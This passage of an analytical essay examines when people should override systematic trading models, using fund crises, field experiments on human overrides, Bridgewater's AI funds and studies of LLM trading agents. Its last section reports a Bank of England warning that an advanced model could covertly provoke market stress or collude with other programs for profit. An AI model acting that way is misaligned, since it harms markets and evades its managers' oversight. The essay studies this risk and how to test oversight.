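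Another large firm, Lingjun, said it had tightened its limits at the very start of the turmoil and restricted its holdings to the 1,800 companies in the three main indexes of large, medium and small companies. It still fell behind its benchmarks, which it blamed partly on a shortage of buyers. Lingjun's earlier cut had a better chance than Longqi's of avoiding losses, but the firm didn't publish figures showing whether it did.

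Yanfu, a Shanghai firm whose founder had worked at Two Sigma, left its models and risk settings alone. It told investors that the lost performance would return if nobody interfered and the fund was not forced to close. Yanfu said some of its products had already "rebounded significantly" on 8 February, according to Fortune's *‘Markets are brutal’* (2024). That is consistent with Longqi's account of what the cut cost. But Yanfu made this claim while urging clients to hold firm, and only about some products. Leading quantitative managers trailed the CSI 500 by an average of 12 percentage points over the two weeks to 8 February, so waiting had been painful too.

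Coded rules didn't prevent large losses either. Baiont, which trades with artificial intelligence, said the fall had triggered its alerts and stop-loss orders, but it still suffered record drawdowns.

Longqi's decision looks no better over a longer period. By the time South China Morning Post published *'Quant quake'* later in February, the CSI 1000, an index of small companies, had risen 18 percent from its close on 5 February. The CSI 2000 was still down 15 percent for the year at the end of the month, while large companies were up 3 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China quants making big cap bets weather stock turmoil* (2024). A fund that moved into large companies in early January and stayed there would have done well, but the fall came before 7 February, so a fund that moved that day sold its small-company shares near the bottom.

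Several firms revised their models during the Lunar New Year holiday that followed. Zhuoshi, one of the worst hit, had its researchers work through the break and launched new versions that put much more money in CSI 500 companies. Lingjun also upgraded its models. The Shanghai Stock Exchange found in *关于对宁波灵均投资管理合伙企业（有限合伙）相关证券账户实施暂停交易措施的决定* (2024) that the firm's programs had sold 1.195 billion yuan of Shanghai shares in the first minute of trading on 19 February, the first trading day after the holiday. The exchange suspended Lingjun's share trading there for three days.

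Lingjun said it had bought more than it sold over the whole day. Its programs were evidently trading too fast for the exchange, and an outside authority stopped them for three days, regardless of the models' signals or the managers' wishes.

Chinese managers still disagree about how to respond to such episodes. In *市场风格切换倒逼量化多头策略生变* (王, 2026), a China Securities Journal article, the founder of a Shanghai firm said that good managers follow their signals in extreme markets and improve the model once things are calm. Another article on the same page quoted a manager, under the pseudonym Zhang Peng, who described such a revision. After the losses of February 2024, his team permanently excluded the smallest 10 percent of companies from all its products, accepting that this would reduce returns somewhat. An index of the smallest shares fell by more than 22 percent between 11 May and 30 July 2026.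 The exclusion would have avoided that fall, but a fair assessment would also have to include whatever those shares earned in the two years before.

### The tariff shock and the losses of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the United States announced sweeping tariffs, and markets fell and rebounded sharply as the policy changed. Trend followers suffered most because each reversal left them holding the wrong positions. Man Group's AHL Diversified programme lost 7.8 percent in nine days of April, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group’s quant hedge funds slide as market volatility roils trend strategies* (2025).

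No published account of these losses names a manager who overrode a trend-following model that April. Jayendran Rajamony called for intervention that year, but he worked in Man Group's stock-picking unit.

Renaissance's funds are another example of how hard it is to judge a manager's restraint from a single month. Its equity fund was hit hardest by the April shock among the firm's outside funds, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance quant funds see steep losses amid tariff turmoil*. By the end of June it was up about 11 percent for the year, The Star reported. A manager who cut the fund's positions during the April losses might have missed much of that recovery. It is not known whether anyone cut them, so the gain cannot be credited to leaving the models alone.

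AQR seems to have followed its model more closely in the first half of 2025. Andrea Frazzini, its head of global stock selection, told Bloomberg that wider differences between companies' returns meant "we can get closer to our model" and take more risk. He was referring to how easily the firm could implement its views. A fund's portfolio can differ from the model's ideal for such practical reasons even when nobody is worried.

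Trend followers did worse. Hedgeweek's *Macro hedge funds outpace trend followers amid market volatility* (2025) cites estimated losses up to May of 18.5 percent at Systematica, 16.3 percent at Transtrend and 15 percent at Aspect Capital. Funds whose managers used their own judgment to bet on economic trends did better, but, as in 2020, these weren't systematic funds whose managers had overruled the models. By December, after the losses, *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget* (Mannix, 2025) was describing new ideas for revising the models to make the strategy less vulnerable to reversals.

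The problem persisted into late 2026. In October, a fall in technology shares and volatile bond prices gave trend followers their worst week in two years, according to Hedgeweek's *Trend-following hedge funds suffer worst week since 2024 amid tech sell-off*. The next month, Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* described sharp swings in share prices triggering further selling by systematic strategies. This selling sounds like the kind of coded risk reduction that worsened the August 2007 losses.

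China's quantitative funds had another bad month in July 2026, when technology shares fell around the world. 王 and 郝 (2026) report in *市场波动成压力测试私募站在策略选择岔路口*, another China Securities Journal article, that the CSI 500 fell 17 percent. Some funds that aimed to beat the index lost over 30 percent, while others beat it by more than 6 percentage points. Managers attributed the gap mainly to how far each fund had been allowed to lean towards technology, recent winners and volatile shares.

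Some of that leaning came from decisions people made before the crisis. According to 王 and 郝, certain managers, whom their article doesn't name, had largely stayed out of the technology boom, then raised their exposure under pressure from poor relative returns and impatient clients, shortly before technology stocks fell. If they did this by loosening the model's limits for as long as the boom lasted, they were overriding it to add risk, much as James Ax did at Renaissance in 1987, but with the opposite result.

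One firm in Shenzhen, also unnamed, said clients had asked almost every week whether it was buying more technology shares. It refused to loosen its limits and trailed its competitors in the first half of the year, but beat its benchmark in July. Some of the funds with the largest losses have since tightened their limits, which was too late to help them in this fall but will protect them from the next such fall in prices.

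## Tests of whether overruling a model improves results

None of these crisis accounts has a control group, which would be a second fund with the same model and lenders where nobody intervened. A proper test would randomly allow or block the change on each of many occasions when a manager wanted to overrule a model. The difference in average profit between the two sets of occasions would measure how much the overrides helped or hurt. Researchers have run similar tests on online prices and shop inventories. No systematic fund appears to have published one, so the evidence from finance is less direct.

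### Tests close to trading

Some evidence concerns the execution algorithms that send a fund's orders to market. Sales traders very rarely intervene in or suspend these algorithms, though they sometimes do when extreme volatility disrupts one, according to research by the firm Aite, reported by Markets Media. These interventions change how orders reach the market but not the fund's target holdings.

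In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues had students trade an asset whose true value the students could work out from its expected dividends. Prices in such markets often rise far above that value and then crash. In thirteen sessions the students could also launch simple trading robots. In some of these sessions they could stop a robot at any time, and in others they had to let it run.

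The researchers expected prices to be most accurate when nobody could stop a robot, because people would then choose more carefully. Instead, bubbles were as large and as frequent in all the robot sessions as in four sessions with only manual trading. Students who traded by hand alongside their robots earned more than the others. But they chose whether to do both, so the extra profit may reflect their skill rather than the combination of methods.

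In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers at a German savings bank to judge ten loans each, before and after seeing an AI model's estimate of the risk of default. The bankers had the final say, and their recommendations matched the model's 70 percent of the time. Their final advice was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

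Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The figures imply that the bankers were right in about 45 percent of the disagreements, slightly worse than chance. They were given the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, so they had no private information.

Bianchi and Brière come closer to estimating the financial cost of overriding a portfolio model. They studied a robo-adviser, a program that warns savers when their holdings have drifted too far from a target and proposes trades to correct this. Savers can ignore the proposal, so the researchers could estimate what full automation would have earned. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (Caro and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving the decision to people cost very little. The stakes are low, however, because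 a saver who ignores the program keeps a slightly unbalanced portfolio, and no lender is about to force its sale.

The pandemic created a natural experiment in 2020, when the New York Stock Exchange, the only one of 13 registered US exchanges that still used human floor traders, suspended floor trading. According to University at Buffalo (2023), Dominik Roesch and his co-authors found that trading became less liquid and prices less efficient. Floor traders evidently helped in that turbulent market. But they don't overrule a fund's model, and a more liquid and efficient market doesn't necessarily raise a particular fund's profits.

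### Systematic and discretionary funds compared

The largest comparison of people and models in hedge funds is *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017). It compares whole systematic funds with whole discretionary ones, whose managers choose the trades themselves. The study started with more than 9,000 funds in a commercial database, covering June 1996 to December 2014. It excluded the smallest funds but kept those that had closed, which reduces survivorship bias.

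A fund can earn a good return just by owning shares in a rising market. To remove such effects, Harvey and colleagues estimated how strongly each group's returns moved with eight well-known sources of return, including shares, bonds and momentum, and subtracted what those exposures would have earned. Discretionary equity funds returned 4.09 percent a year above cash. The share market accounted for 2.51 percentage points of that and the other sources for 0.36, which left an adjusted return of 1.22 percent.

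| Type of fund | Return above cash | Adjusted return | Volatility of adjusted return | Adjusted return per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic funds earn slightly more per unit of volatility than discretionary funds, both among equity funds and among macro funds, which bet on broad markets such as currencies and interest rates. But the evidence for a real difference is weak. The gap in adjusted returns between the two macro groups is 3.28 points a year, with a t-statistic of 1.66, and researchers usually want about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance. For equity funds, the gap in adjusted returns is close to zero.

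The adjustment also credits systematic macro funds for acting as a kind of crisis insurance. Their returns somewhat resemble those of an options buyer, who gains when share prices swing violently and loses a little the rest of the time. Harvey and colleagues estimate that this lowered the funds' returns by 3.21 points a year, and they add that amount back. All of them had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds and so stood to benefit from their conclusion that investors' distrust of such funds may be unjustified.

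These results bear only indirectly on overrides, partly because a fund counted as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm," "computer," "model" or "system." JWH could easily have qualified, even though it reserved the right to override its "computer-generated signals." The systematic group's returns therefore include any gains or losses from its managers' overrides.

Like the human-run funds of 2020, the discretionary group had no models to overrule, but the comparison is still evidence against assuming that either people or models generally invest better. Returns also differed much more between individual funds than between the group averages. Within each of the four groups, the fund at the 75th percentile beat the fund at the 25th by 5.5 to 7.7 points a year before risk adjustment.

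### Blocking overrides at random

Retailers have come closest to the coin-toss test. At Zalando, a European online fashion company, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override it by cutting a price further. During the period studied, overrides affected about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of these overrides at random. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

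Their first experiment, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocked only the overrides that a company formula rated as poor. The formula compares the profit margin predicted at the manager's price with the one predicted at the algorithm's price. Blocking these overrides raised profits. The second experiment, on 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked all overrides. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly, because the ban also blocked highly rated overrides, which had been raising profits.

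Zalando's managers also had to propose the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each. A fund manager who halves a whole portfolio has the same problem, because this halves every position, including those that don't worry the manager.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that merchants at a car-parts retailer significantly reduced profits, on average, when they overrode a data-driven tool. But the merchants beat the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and did worse on mature and declining ones. New products have short sales histories, so the merchants seem to have helped where the tool had little data.

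In a later experiment at a US car-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues gave people a different role, letting them adjust the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm. Caro and colleagues report that profits rose by 4.92 percent on average. The gains were again largest where there was little past data, as well as for high-margin products and products from large suppliers. The different role may not explain the better result, because the products and software may also have differed between the two experiments. But it could matter, because the algorithm still calculates the order after a person changes the forecast.

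### Good overrides and bad ones

In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Large changes to the computer's forecast tended to improve it, while small ones often made it worse. A manager may make a large change for a specific reason, such as losing a big customer, whereas a small change may be little more than tinkering. Results also differed between companies, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) note in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*.

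In Fildes's data, reducing the forecast helped more often than increasing it, perhaps because sales staff tend to be optimistic. Reductions are not always safer, though. At another retailer, managers could override a model that recommended which products to stock. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, 7 percent of their changes for company-owned stores were downward, compared with 37 percent for independent stores, whose owners had their own preferences. Many of those reductions removed products that would probably have sold.

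*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a researcher's summary of what seems to be the same study, attributes such results to pressure from stakeholders and misaligned incentives. Fund managers face this pressure too. For example, Chinese clients pushed for more technology shares before the fall of July 2026. In a crash, worried clients are more likely to push for a cut in holdings.

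Evidence from hiring is less favourable to discretion. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. They found that, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. The researchers did not assign the overrides at random, but the pattern is hard to explain if the managers knew better than the test.

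In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation about a defendant. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes research on 62 judges, some of whom beat the algorithm, perhaps because they used extra information well. The researchers trained a program on additional facts from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless. These facts made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions but worse at predicting the other judges' decisions. With so few judges, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that most people have access to useful information and only some can tell which parts matter.

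People can also fail to act when a model is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to intervene on an algorithm's least accurate recommendations. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to catch such errors and concluded that most research gives little reason to think people can.

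### Broken legs

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overruling a formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the formula has no data on the injury, which outweighs everything the formula does use. Meehl accepted such exceptions, but he warned that people who are free to make them will do so far too often.

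The false accounts that caused stock D to fall in the earlier example would qualify, but a fall in the whole market usually would not, because the model's data already include it.

Even a manager with good judgment will see too many reasons to override a model if the model rarely misses a decisive fact. Suppose it misses one on 2 of the year's 250 trading days. The manager recognizes 90 percent of these cases, but also wrongly sees one on 5 percent of the other days. The manager will then override the model about 14 times a year, and 12.4 of those overrides, or about 87 percent, will be mistakes. Only 1.8 will be justified.

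Whether this matters depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a justified override saves 10 units of profit, and sitting out an ordinary day costs 0.2 units, the average daily gain in the earlier example of the trader John. The manager gains 18 units from justified overrides and loses about 2.5 from false alarms, so the overrides are worth making. But if each false alarm costs more than about 1.5 units, the overrides lose money overall. Many days in a crisis are expensive to miss. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the Friday rebound of August 2007 earned about 45 times as much as an average day that year.

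People also tend to give their own opinion the same weight whether or not they know something the model doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting. Suppose a model predicts that a share will rise 4 percent and an analyst predicts a fall of 6 percent. An analyst who always splits the difference will predict a fall of 1 percent. That forecast gives the model too much weight if the analyst has proof of fraud, and too little if the analyst is only nervous.

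*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found similar compromises among 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions. Each chose a portfolio, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the choice. Of the 81 percent who made changes, nearly all moved towards the recommendation, but on average they went only about halfway. The researchers randomly assigned aggressive or cautious advice, and about 37 percent of the difference between the two showed up in the final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their return per unit of risk.

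Halving a systematic fund's positions is also a compromise between the model's portfolio and cash. It can make sense as insurance against the fund being closed. It is an odd response to information, since a manager who knew that prices would keep falling would want to sell everything.

Caro and colleagues report that Balakrishnan and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which was to tell people which inputs an algorithm uses. This helped them recognise when they had information the algorithm lacked. A fund could give its risk committee a list of its model's inputs before a crisis, so that nobody overrides the model because of a price fall already reflected in those inputs.

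### Losing faith after an error

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on a formula that forecasts better than they do. In their experiments, people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. A column in Institutional Investor applied the idea to fund managers and their clients, many of whom accept that AI can improve other industries but not investing.

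The owners of a trading model see it make plenty of errors. Even John's strategy, which wins on 60 percent of days, will lose on five or more days in a row about three times every two years if daily results are independent. The accounts show the model's losses each evening but not what a manager's own rejected ideas would have lost.

People are not always averse to algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also cites experiments in which ordinary people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person. People also tend to be less reluctant to use an algorithm when they keep some control. Mark Rzepczynski, an investment practitioner quoted in the column, suggested that managers would be happy with a model if they could adjust its output by 10 percent. The columnist objected that this dilutes the forecasts. Allowing adjustments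 might still be worthwhile if it stopped the same managers from switching the model off in a bad week, but none of these experiments tested that.

Feedback on people's own judgment can also help. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, the share of managers who delegated the choice to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 percent after they learned how good their own choices had been.

### From shops to market crises

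These results are hard to apply to a crisis, mainly because there are few crisis overrides to study, whereas Zalando could collect its evidence across hundreds of thousands of products. If a manager's overrides were right 60 percent of the time, a fund would need about 190 independent overrides to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that record from coin tosses by the usual statistical standard. At one override a year, that would take almost two centuries.

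Zalando's method of sorting overrides might also fail just when a fund needed it, because it relies on the company's own predictions of what a manager's change would cost. In August 2007, Renaissance's model was predicting record gains, so a similar filter would have rated Simons's cuts as terrible whether or not the model still worked.

The car-parts merchants did best where sales history was short, but this does not necessarily mean that people will do well in a crisis, when data is also scarce. The merchants had presumably launched many new products before and could recognise signs of success, while a manager facing a crisis unlike any earlier one lacks that experience as well as the data.

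The retail experiments also measured average profit, which doesn't account for the risk of ruin. A shop that stocks the wrong brake pads loses only a few sales. For a leveraged fund, an override that reduces average profit could still be right if it makes ruin less likely, as in the earlier example of the manager who halves positions despite expecting a rebound.

Even a perfectly run randomized experiment on funds could mislead, because one fund's override changes the results of other funds, unlike a shop's decision to stock fewer brake pads, which doesn't affect other shops. Suppose that five of the ten identical funds in the earlier example, chosen at random, sell half of their $600 million of positions, and each sale again moves prices by 0.5 percent. The five funds that keep everything lose 2.5 percent, or $15 million each, while the first fund to sell loses only half as much. The experiment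 would show that selling helped, even though no fund would have lost anything if none had sold.

According to Caro and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues found that hotel managers had valuable information their pricing algorithm lacked, but changed prices too seldom to benefit from it. Handing prices over to the algorithm improved results. A fund manager who has moved into cash may be equally slow to buy back, and in August 2007 a one-day delay was enough to miss much of the recovery.

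Firms could also choose their models with overrides in mind. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show mathematically that the best policy for someone who follows it exactly can be a poor one for someone who follows it only in part. In the simulated week of August 2007, selling everything on Thursday evening did far less damage at 2:1 leverage than at 8:1. A firm that expects its managers to panic and sell should probably choose the lower leverage, even though it earns less in ordinary weeks.

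A fund could also use its managers' knowledge without letting them make the final decision. Flicker developed a method that asks managers for a forecast, corrects it for bias and lets a program calculate the order. Across eight experiments on inventory decisions, it beat both managers who placed orders directly and algorithms that used no input from managers. A fund's manager could state the probability that prices will recover next week, and a program could calculate how much to cut the fund's positions. In the earlier example with selling costs of $3 million, the program would halve the positions if the manager said 70 percent and leave them unchanged if the manager said 85. To learn before the next crisis how far to trust such forecasts, the fund could record them in ordinary volatile weeks without trading on them.

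## How much autonomy the models really had

Autonomy can mean two things for a trading model. Decision autonomy means making ordinary trades without a person's approval. Freedom from interruption means that nobody can in practice stop or change the trading. A model can select every trade automatically while people watch it all day and can stop it in seconds. The strategy run by John, the trader in Narang's book, has plenty of decision autonomy but very little freedom from interruption, because John watches for reasons to step in.

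A program that only recommends purchases has no decision autonomy. But if its owners approve a large purchase and buyers for that asset then disappear, the owners can't undo the program's choice.

### What it takes to interrupt a model

To interrupt a model effectively, someone must have the authority to stop it, notice the trouble in time, understand enough to judge whether the model is wrong, be able to act without ruinous cost, and be willing to act. If each condition holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59 percent of the time. Giving staff an undisputed right to stop the model makes authority certain but raises that figure only to 66 percent. If a crisis lowers the probability of each condition to 70 percent, all five hold together 17 percent of the time. Several conditions probably do worsen together, since a fast market leaves less time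 to notice trouble and makes selling more expensive.

The table shows which condition was most in doubt in some of the episodes described earlier. LTCM had no model to override, but its partners needed the same conditions to cut their portfolio.

| Episode | Condition in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LTCM, June and July 1998 | Willingness | The partners could still sell, but mostly changed the mix of their positions |
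| LTCM, late August 1998 | Bearable cost | Their markets had almost no buyers |
| Quantitative stock funds, August 2007 | Understanding | Managers could see their losses but not who was selling or how much remained |
| Renaissance's outside funds, 2020 | Understanding or willingness | The losses were plain, but no account describes anyone adjusting the hedges by hand |
| Russian shares, 2022 | Bearable cost | Sanctions and exchange closures left most investors unable to trade at all |
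| Longqi, February 2024 | Noticing in time | Staff tightened the limits one day before the rebound |

In March 2020, all five conditions for an effective power to interrupt the model seem to have held for BlackRock's Jeffrey Rosenberg. He knew which of the model's inputs were out of date, and he could reduce their weight without selling the whole portfolio into a falling market. But nobody has published what the change earned or lost.

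At Renaissance in August 2007, the executives had the authority to cut the model's positions, saw the losses and found buyers. Three of the four were willing to cut, or at least not opposed. The executives disagreed about whether the model was wrong. People can halve a model's positions without understanding the model, but they need to know whether doing so will help.

A firm may be unwilling to intervene in its models even when there is no crisis. According to the SEC, Two Sigma left known vulnerabilities in some of its models unaddressed for more than four years.

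### What rare overrides prove

Simons claimed that he never overrode the model. If people could have stepped in for decades and hardly ever did, the model had decision autonomy, since they left nearly all the trades to it. That doesn't mean it was free from interruption. Overrides may be rare because attentive staff seldom find anything to correct, because staff can't tell when the model is wrong, or because they have bound themselves not to act even when they can tell.

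A record without overrides is only weak evidence for one of these explanations over another. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of needing correction in any given year. Staff who catch every such case would still go ten years without an override about 35 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for staff who catch none. Ten years without an override is therefore only about three times as likely with staff who catch nothing as with staff who catch everything.

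A fund could get better evidence by planting faults. Suppose it feeds 20 bad orders into a copy of its trading system, mixed with thousands of good ones, and tells staff to behave as they would on a normal day. These invented results show how the explanations would differ:

| Why overrides are rare | Faults staff report | Faults staff try to stop | Faults they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model seldom needs correcting | 18 | 18 | 18 |
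| Staff can't judge the model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff have bound themselves not to act | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody is able to stop the program | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Only the last row describes a program that is free from interruption. The test is limited because a planted fault has a right answer, which a market crisis may lack. Staff who spot a misplaced decimal point may still not know whether a strategy has stopped working. To test that, the fund would need a log of the occasions when someone considered stepping in and decided against it, with the reasons written down at the time.

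Renaissance has published no such log, and the stories about it fit more than one explanation. In 1990, Simons wanted to buy gold but gave way to Berlekamp, which looks like self-restraint enforced by a colleague. Before internet shares fell in 2000, Brown trusted the computer and later admitted that he hadn't appreciated the risk, which looks like an inability to judge it. In August 2007, the executives cut positions. They could therefore abandon their restraint within a day, which they couldn't have done under a contract that required their clients' consent. Medallion's model made an enormous number of decisions by itself, but people could always intervene.

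Nominal supervision can also do harm. Green, who studied government algorithms rather than trading, argues that requiring a person to oversee a flawed program gives a false sense of security and lets institutions shift blame onto junior staff. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. A fund could do much the same by running the planted-fault test before launching a model.

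### What an off switch keeps back

A fund that keeps an off switch can still delegate important decisions to a model. A pension fund can likewise dismiss a human manager at short notice, but until then the manager chooses the investments, and dismissal doesn't undo any losses.

When Simons reduced Renaissance's positions, he decided roughly how much the firm would hold, but there is no sign that he chose which of its thousands of stocks to keep. A person who takes over a systematic fund during a crisis inherits a portfolio that nobody chose by hand and that few people could rebuild.

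How much a fund has delegated to a trading program depends on how much the program can lose before someone stops it, plus the cost of selling its positions. For example, a fund might have $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions. In a calm market, staff might notice a problem within an hour, after the positions have lost 0.5 percent, and sell everything at a cost of 1 percent. The total is $3 million, or 12 percent of the fund's capital. In a crisis, they might take a day to be sure there is a problem, while the positions lose 3 percent, and selling might cost 4 percent. The total is then $14 million, or 56 percent of capital.

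The off-switch argument is therefore nearly right for a fund whose staff watch closely and can sell at low cost. But it is wrong for the same fund in a panic, even though the staff still have the switch and the same authority.

### Funds said to run without people

Aidyia, a Hong Kong firm, made one of the boldest early claims of autonomy. Its chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, said its new stock fund would keep trading "if we all die", as Metz (2016) reported for WIRED in *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund*. This is a claim about decision autonomy. Aidyia's staff could still interrupt the program, and the same article notes that they would continue to modify the system as needed. People also decided when to start and how much to risk. Goertzel had said in an earlier interview that the fund would start small (Wan, *Hong Kong start-up to bet millions on hedge fund*).

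William Mok, founder of the Tech Trader Fund in San Francisco, told Markets Media that the fund had traded for 12 months without human interaction, then conceded that "maybe it's 99% machine." The fund also paid outside companies to do much of its administration. The 99 percent figure is a poor measure of human control, because the remaining 1 percent could include the decision to shut the fund down.

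Unusual events had caught AI-run funds off guard before the short squeeze of January 2021. The analyst quoted by Kahn cited the Brexit vote, a Greek referendum and Donald Trump's election. These votes were scheduled, so a manager who couldn't predict the results could still have known weeks ahead that the model's data contained few similar events. The manager could then have reduced positions the day before the vote, though doing so might not have been profitable.

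### What people still decide at Two Sigma and Bridgewater

Two Sigma described its division of labour in an interview for *Schroder GAIA Two Sigma Diversified* (2017), a Schroders promotional document for a fund with about 200 strategies. Portfolio managers chose the models and set their weights. Programs then combined the models' forecasts and calculated the target portfolio. Traders could place orders manually or automatically, and were "adaptive, especially in times of market stress." A risk team used automated tools to spot unusual markets and adjusted the fund's "risk aversion" as it saw fit.

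Risk aversion is a number in the optimizer, and changing it is a very efficient way to intervene. In a textbook version with a single stock and no trading costs, the best position as a share of the fund's capital is

position = f / (λ × σ²)

where f is the forecast return, σ is the stock's volatility and λ is risk aversion. If the forecast is 1 percent, volatility is 10 percent and λ is 2, the fund puts half its capital into the stock. If the risk team raises λ to 4, the fund puts in a quarter. With many stocks, doubling λ halves every position in the same way. The program still picks the stocks and generates the orders, so the fund may look fully automatic on a day when people have made its most important decision.

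In July 2024, Bridgewater Associates, a large Connecticut hedge-fund firm, launched a fund of almost $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, reported that the firm had first tried the strategy with about $100 million from its main fund. Greg Jensen, a co-chief investment officer, was to run the new fund and said that people would help with risk management, data acquisition and trade execution. Investors often asked him how he would stop the machine getting out of control. A second-hand account of the plan in The Wealth Advisor mentions a manual "kill switch". It also reports that the AI executes the trades, but Jensen's own description is better evidence on that point.

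The business has grown since. *Bridgewater Associates, LP*, a summary of the firm's regulatory filings, lists two funds of its AI division, AIA Labs, with gross assets of about $3.7 billion and $3.3 billion in an August 2026 filing. Gross assets include borrowed money, so the clients' stake may be smaller. According to the firm's March 2026 brochure, an Investment Committee of people is responsible for portfolio risk and for delegating authority over investment decisions. Another group checks positions daily against each client's guidelines. Bridgewater also discloses that it uses AI tools directly for investment decisions in some strategies.

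Bridgewater's *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools* discloses that AI generates the "investment logic" of the firm's AIA Labs Macro Strategy. That phrase could mean rules that a conventional program follows, or new reasoning behind each day's trades. People can examine a rule for weeks and back-test it before it is used to trade real money. They would have far less time to examine new reasoning every day, perhaps only minutes in a crisis. This difference matters more to human control than whether there is a kill switch.

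Bridgewater's public statements also differ on whether people can understand the system. *AIA Labs*, a page aimed partly at recruits, sets the goal of a "fully artificial investor" and describes systems that produce explanations of their logic so that people can question it. Bridgewater warns in its brochure that AI's opacity can make review harder as it takes on more complex tasks. The difference probably reflects the documents' purposes, since the brochure is a legal disclosure and the page is partly for recruiting. An explanation also helps a risk manager only if it accurately describes why the system proposed the trade.

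### Trading agents and their owners' settings

The most detailed evidence on AI agents comes from cryptocurrency trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers' own laboratory built both systems. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded users' real money for 21 days, and each agent decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. The second had 500 to 599 agents in total between June and August 2026, mostly trading simulated money at live prices.

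The agents in the second system could trade without approval, but their owners' settings largely determined how much they risked. Owners chose a risk level from 1 to 5, and each extra level raised leverage by about 0.4. Market conditions made almost no difference to leverage. When Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by recent volatility, the median leverage was 5:1 in every group. A typical hourly price move was 0.31 percent in the calmest group and 1.75 percent in the most volatile, which at 5:1 is 1.5 and 8.8 percent of the money behind the position. The trading system forcibly closed 0.7 percent of positions in the calmest group and 4.3 percent in the most volatile.

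Telling the agents to think about risk did not help. The laboratory instructed them to state how far the price could move before a forced closure. They did so in 45 percent of new trades but did not make the positions any smaller, and 5.8 percent of those trades ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest. Barton and colleagues conclude that a limit has to operate on the order itself. The same argument for coded risk reduction applies to older systematic funds.

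Owners could also have less control than they appeared to. In the first system, the settings capped how often an agent traded, even if its written instructions encouraged more trading. In the second, written instructions routinely overrode the trading frequency setting, so an owner who had chosen a low frequency might have wrongly believed that it limited the agent.

These agents' results are a poor guide to what a hedge fund would earn. Only about 16 percent of the real-money accounts in the first system made a profit, and the second system's agents lost money overall. But the results do show that a program can make thousands of unsupervised decisions while a person's initial choice determines most of the risk. One combination of trading style and frequency accounted for almost two-thirds of the forced closures but only about 11 percent of positions.

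### What financial authorities have said

Official figures suggest that fully autonomous AI was rare in British finance in 2024. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites a survey in which firms reported some autonomous decision-making in 55 percent of their uses of AI, and full autonomy in 2 percent. The survey covered AI uses across the whole financial sector, including customer service and fraud detection as well as trading. It counted each use equally, regardless of the money involved, so a trading system that handled large sums counted the same as a chatbot.

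The Bank reported that autonomous AI models did not yet appear to be widely used in trading. Hedge funds and trading firms that used neural networks, which are flexible but hard to interpret, mostly placed them inside rule-based systems with people involved. Firms were experimenting with more independent strategies, but they were short of good data, and risk managers might not understand why such a model had taken a position.

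The Bank also warned that an advanced model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely, or could collude with other programs, without its managers intending it or knowing. An off switch might not address this danger, because most overrides in a crisis follow losses and such a model would be making money. Managers who wait for a loss before looking closely at a model might never examine this one.

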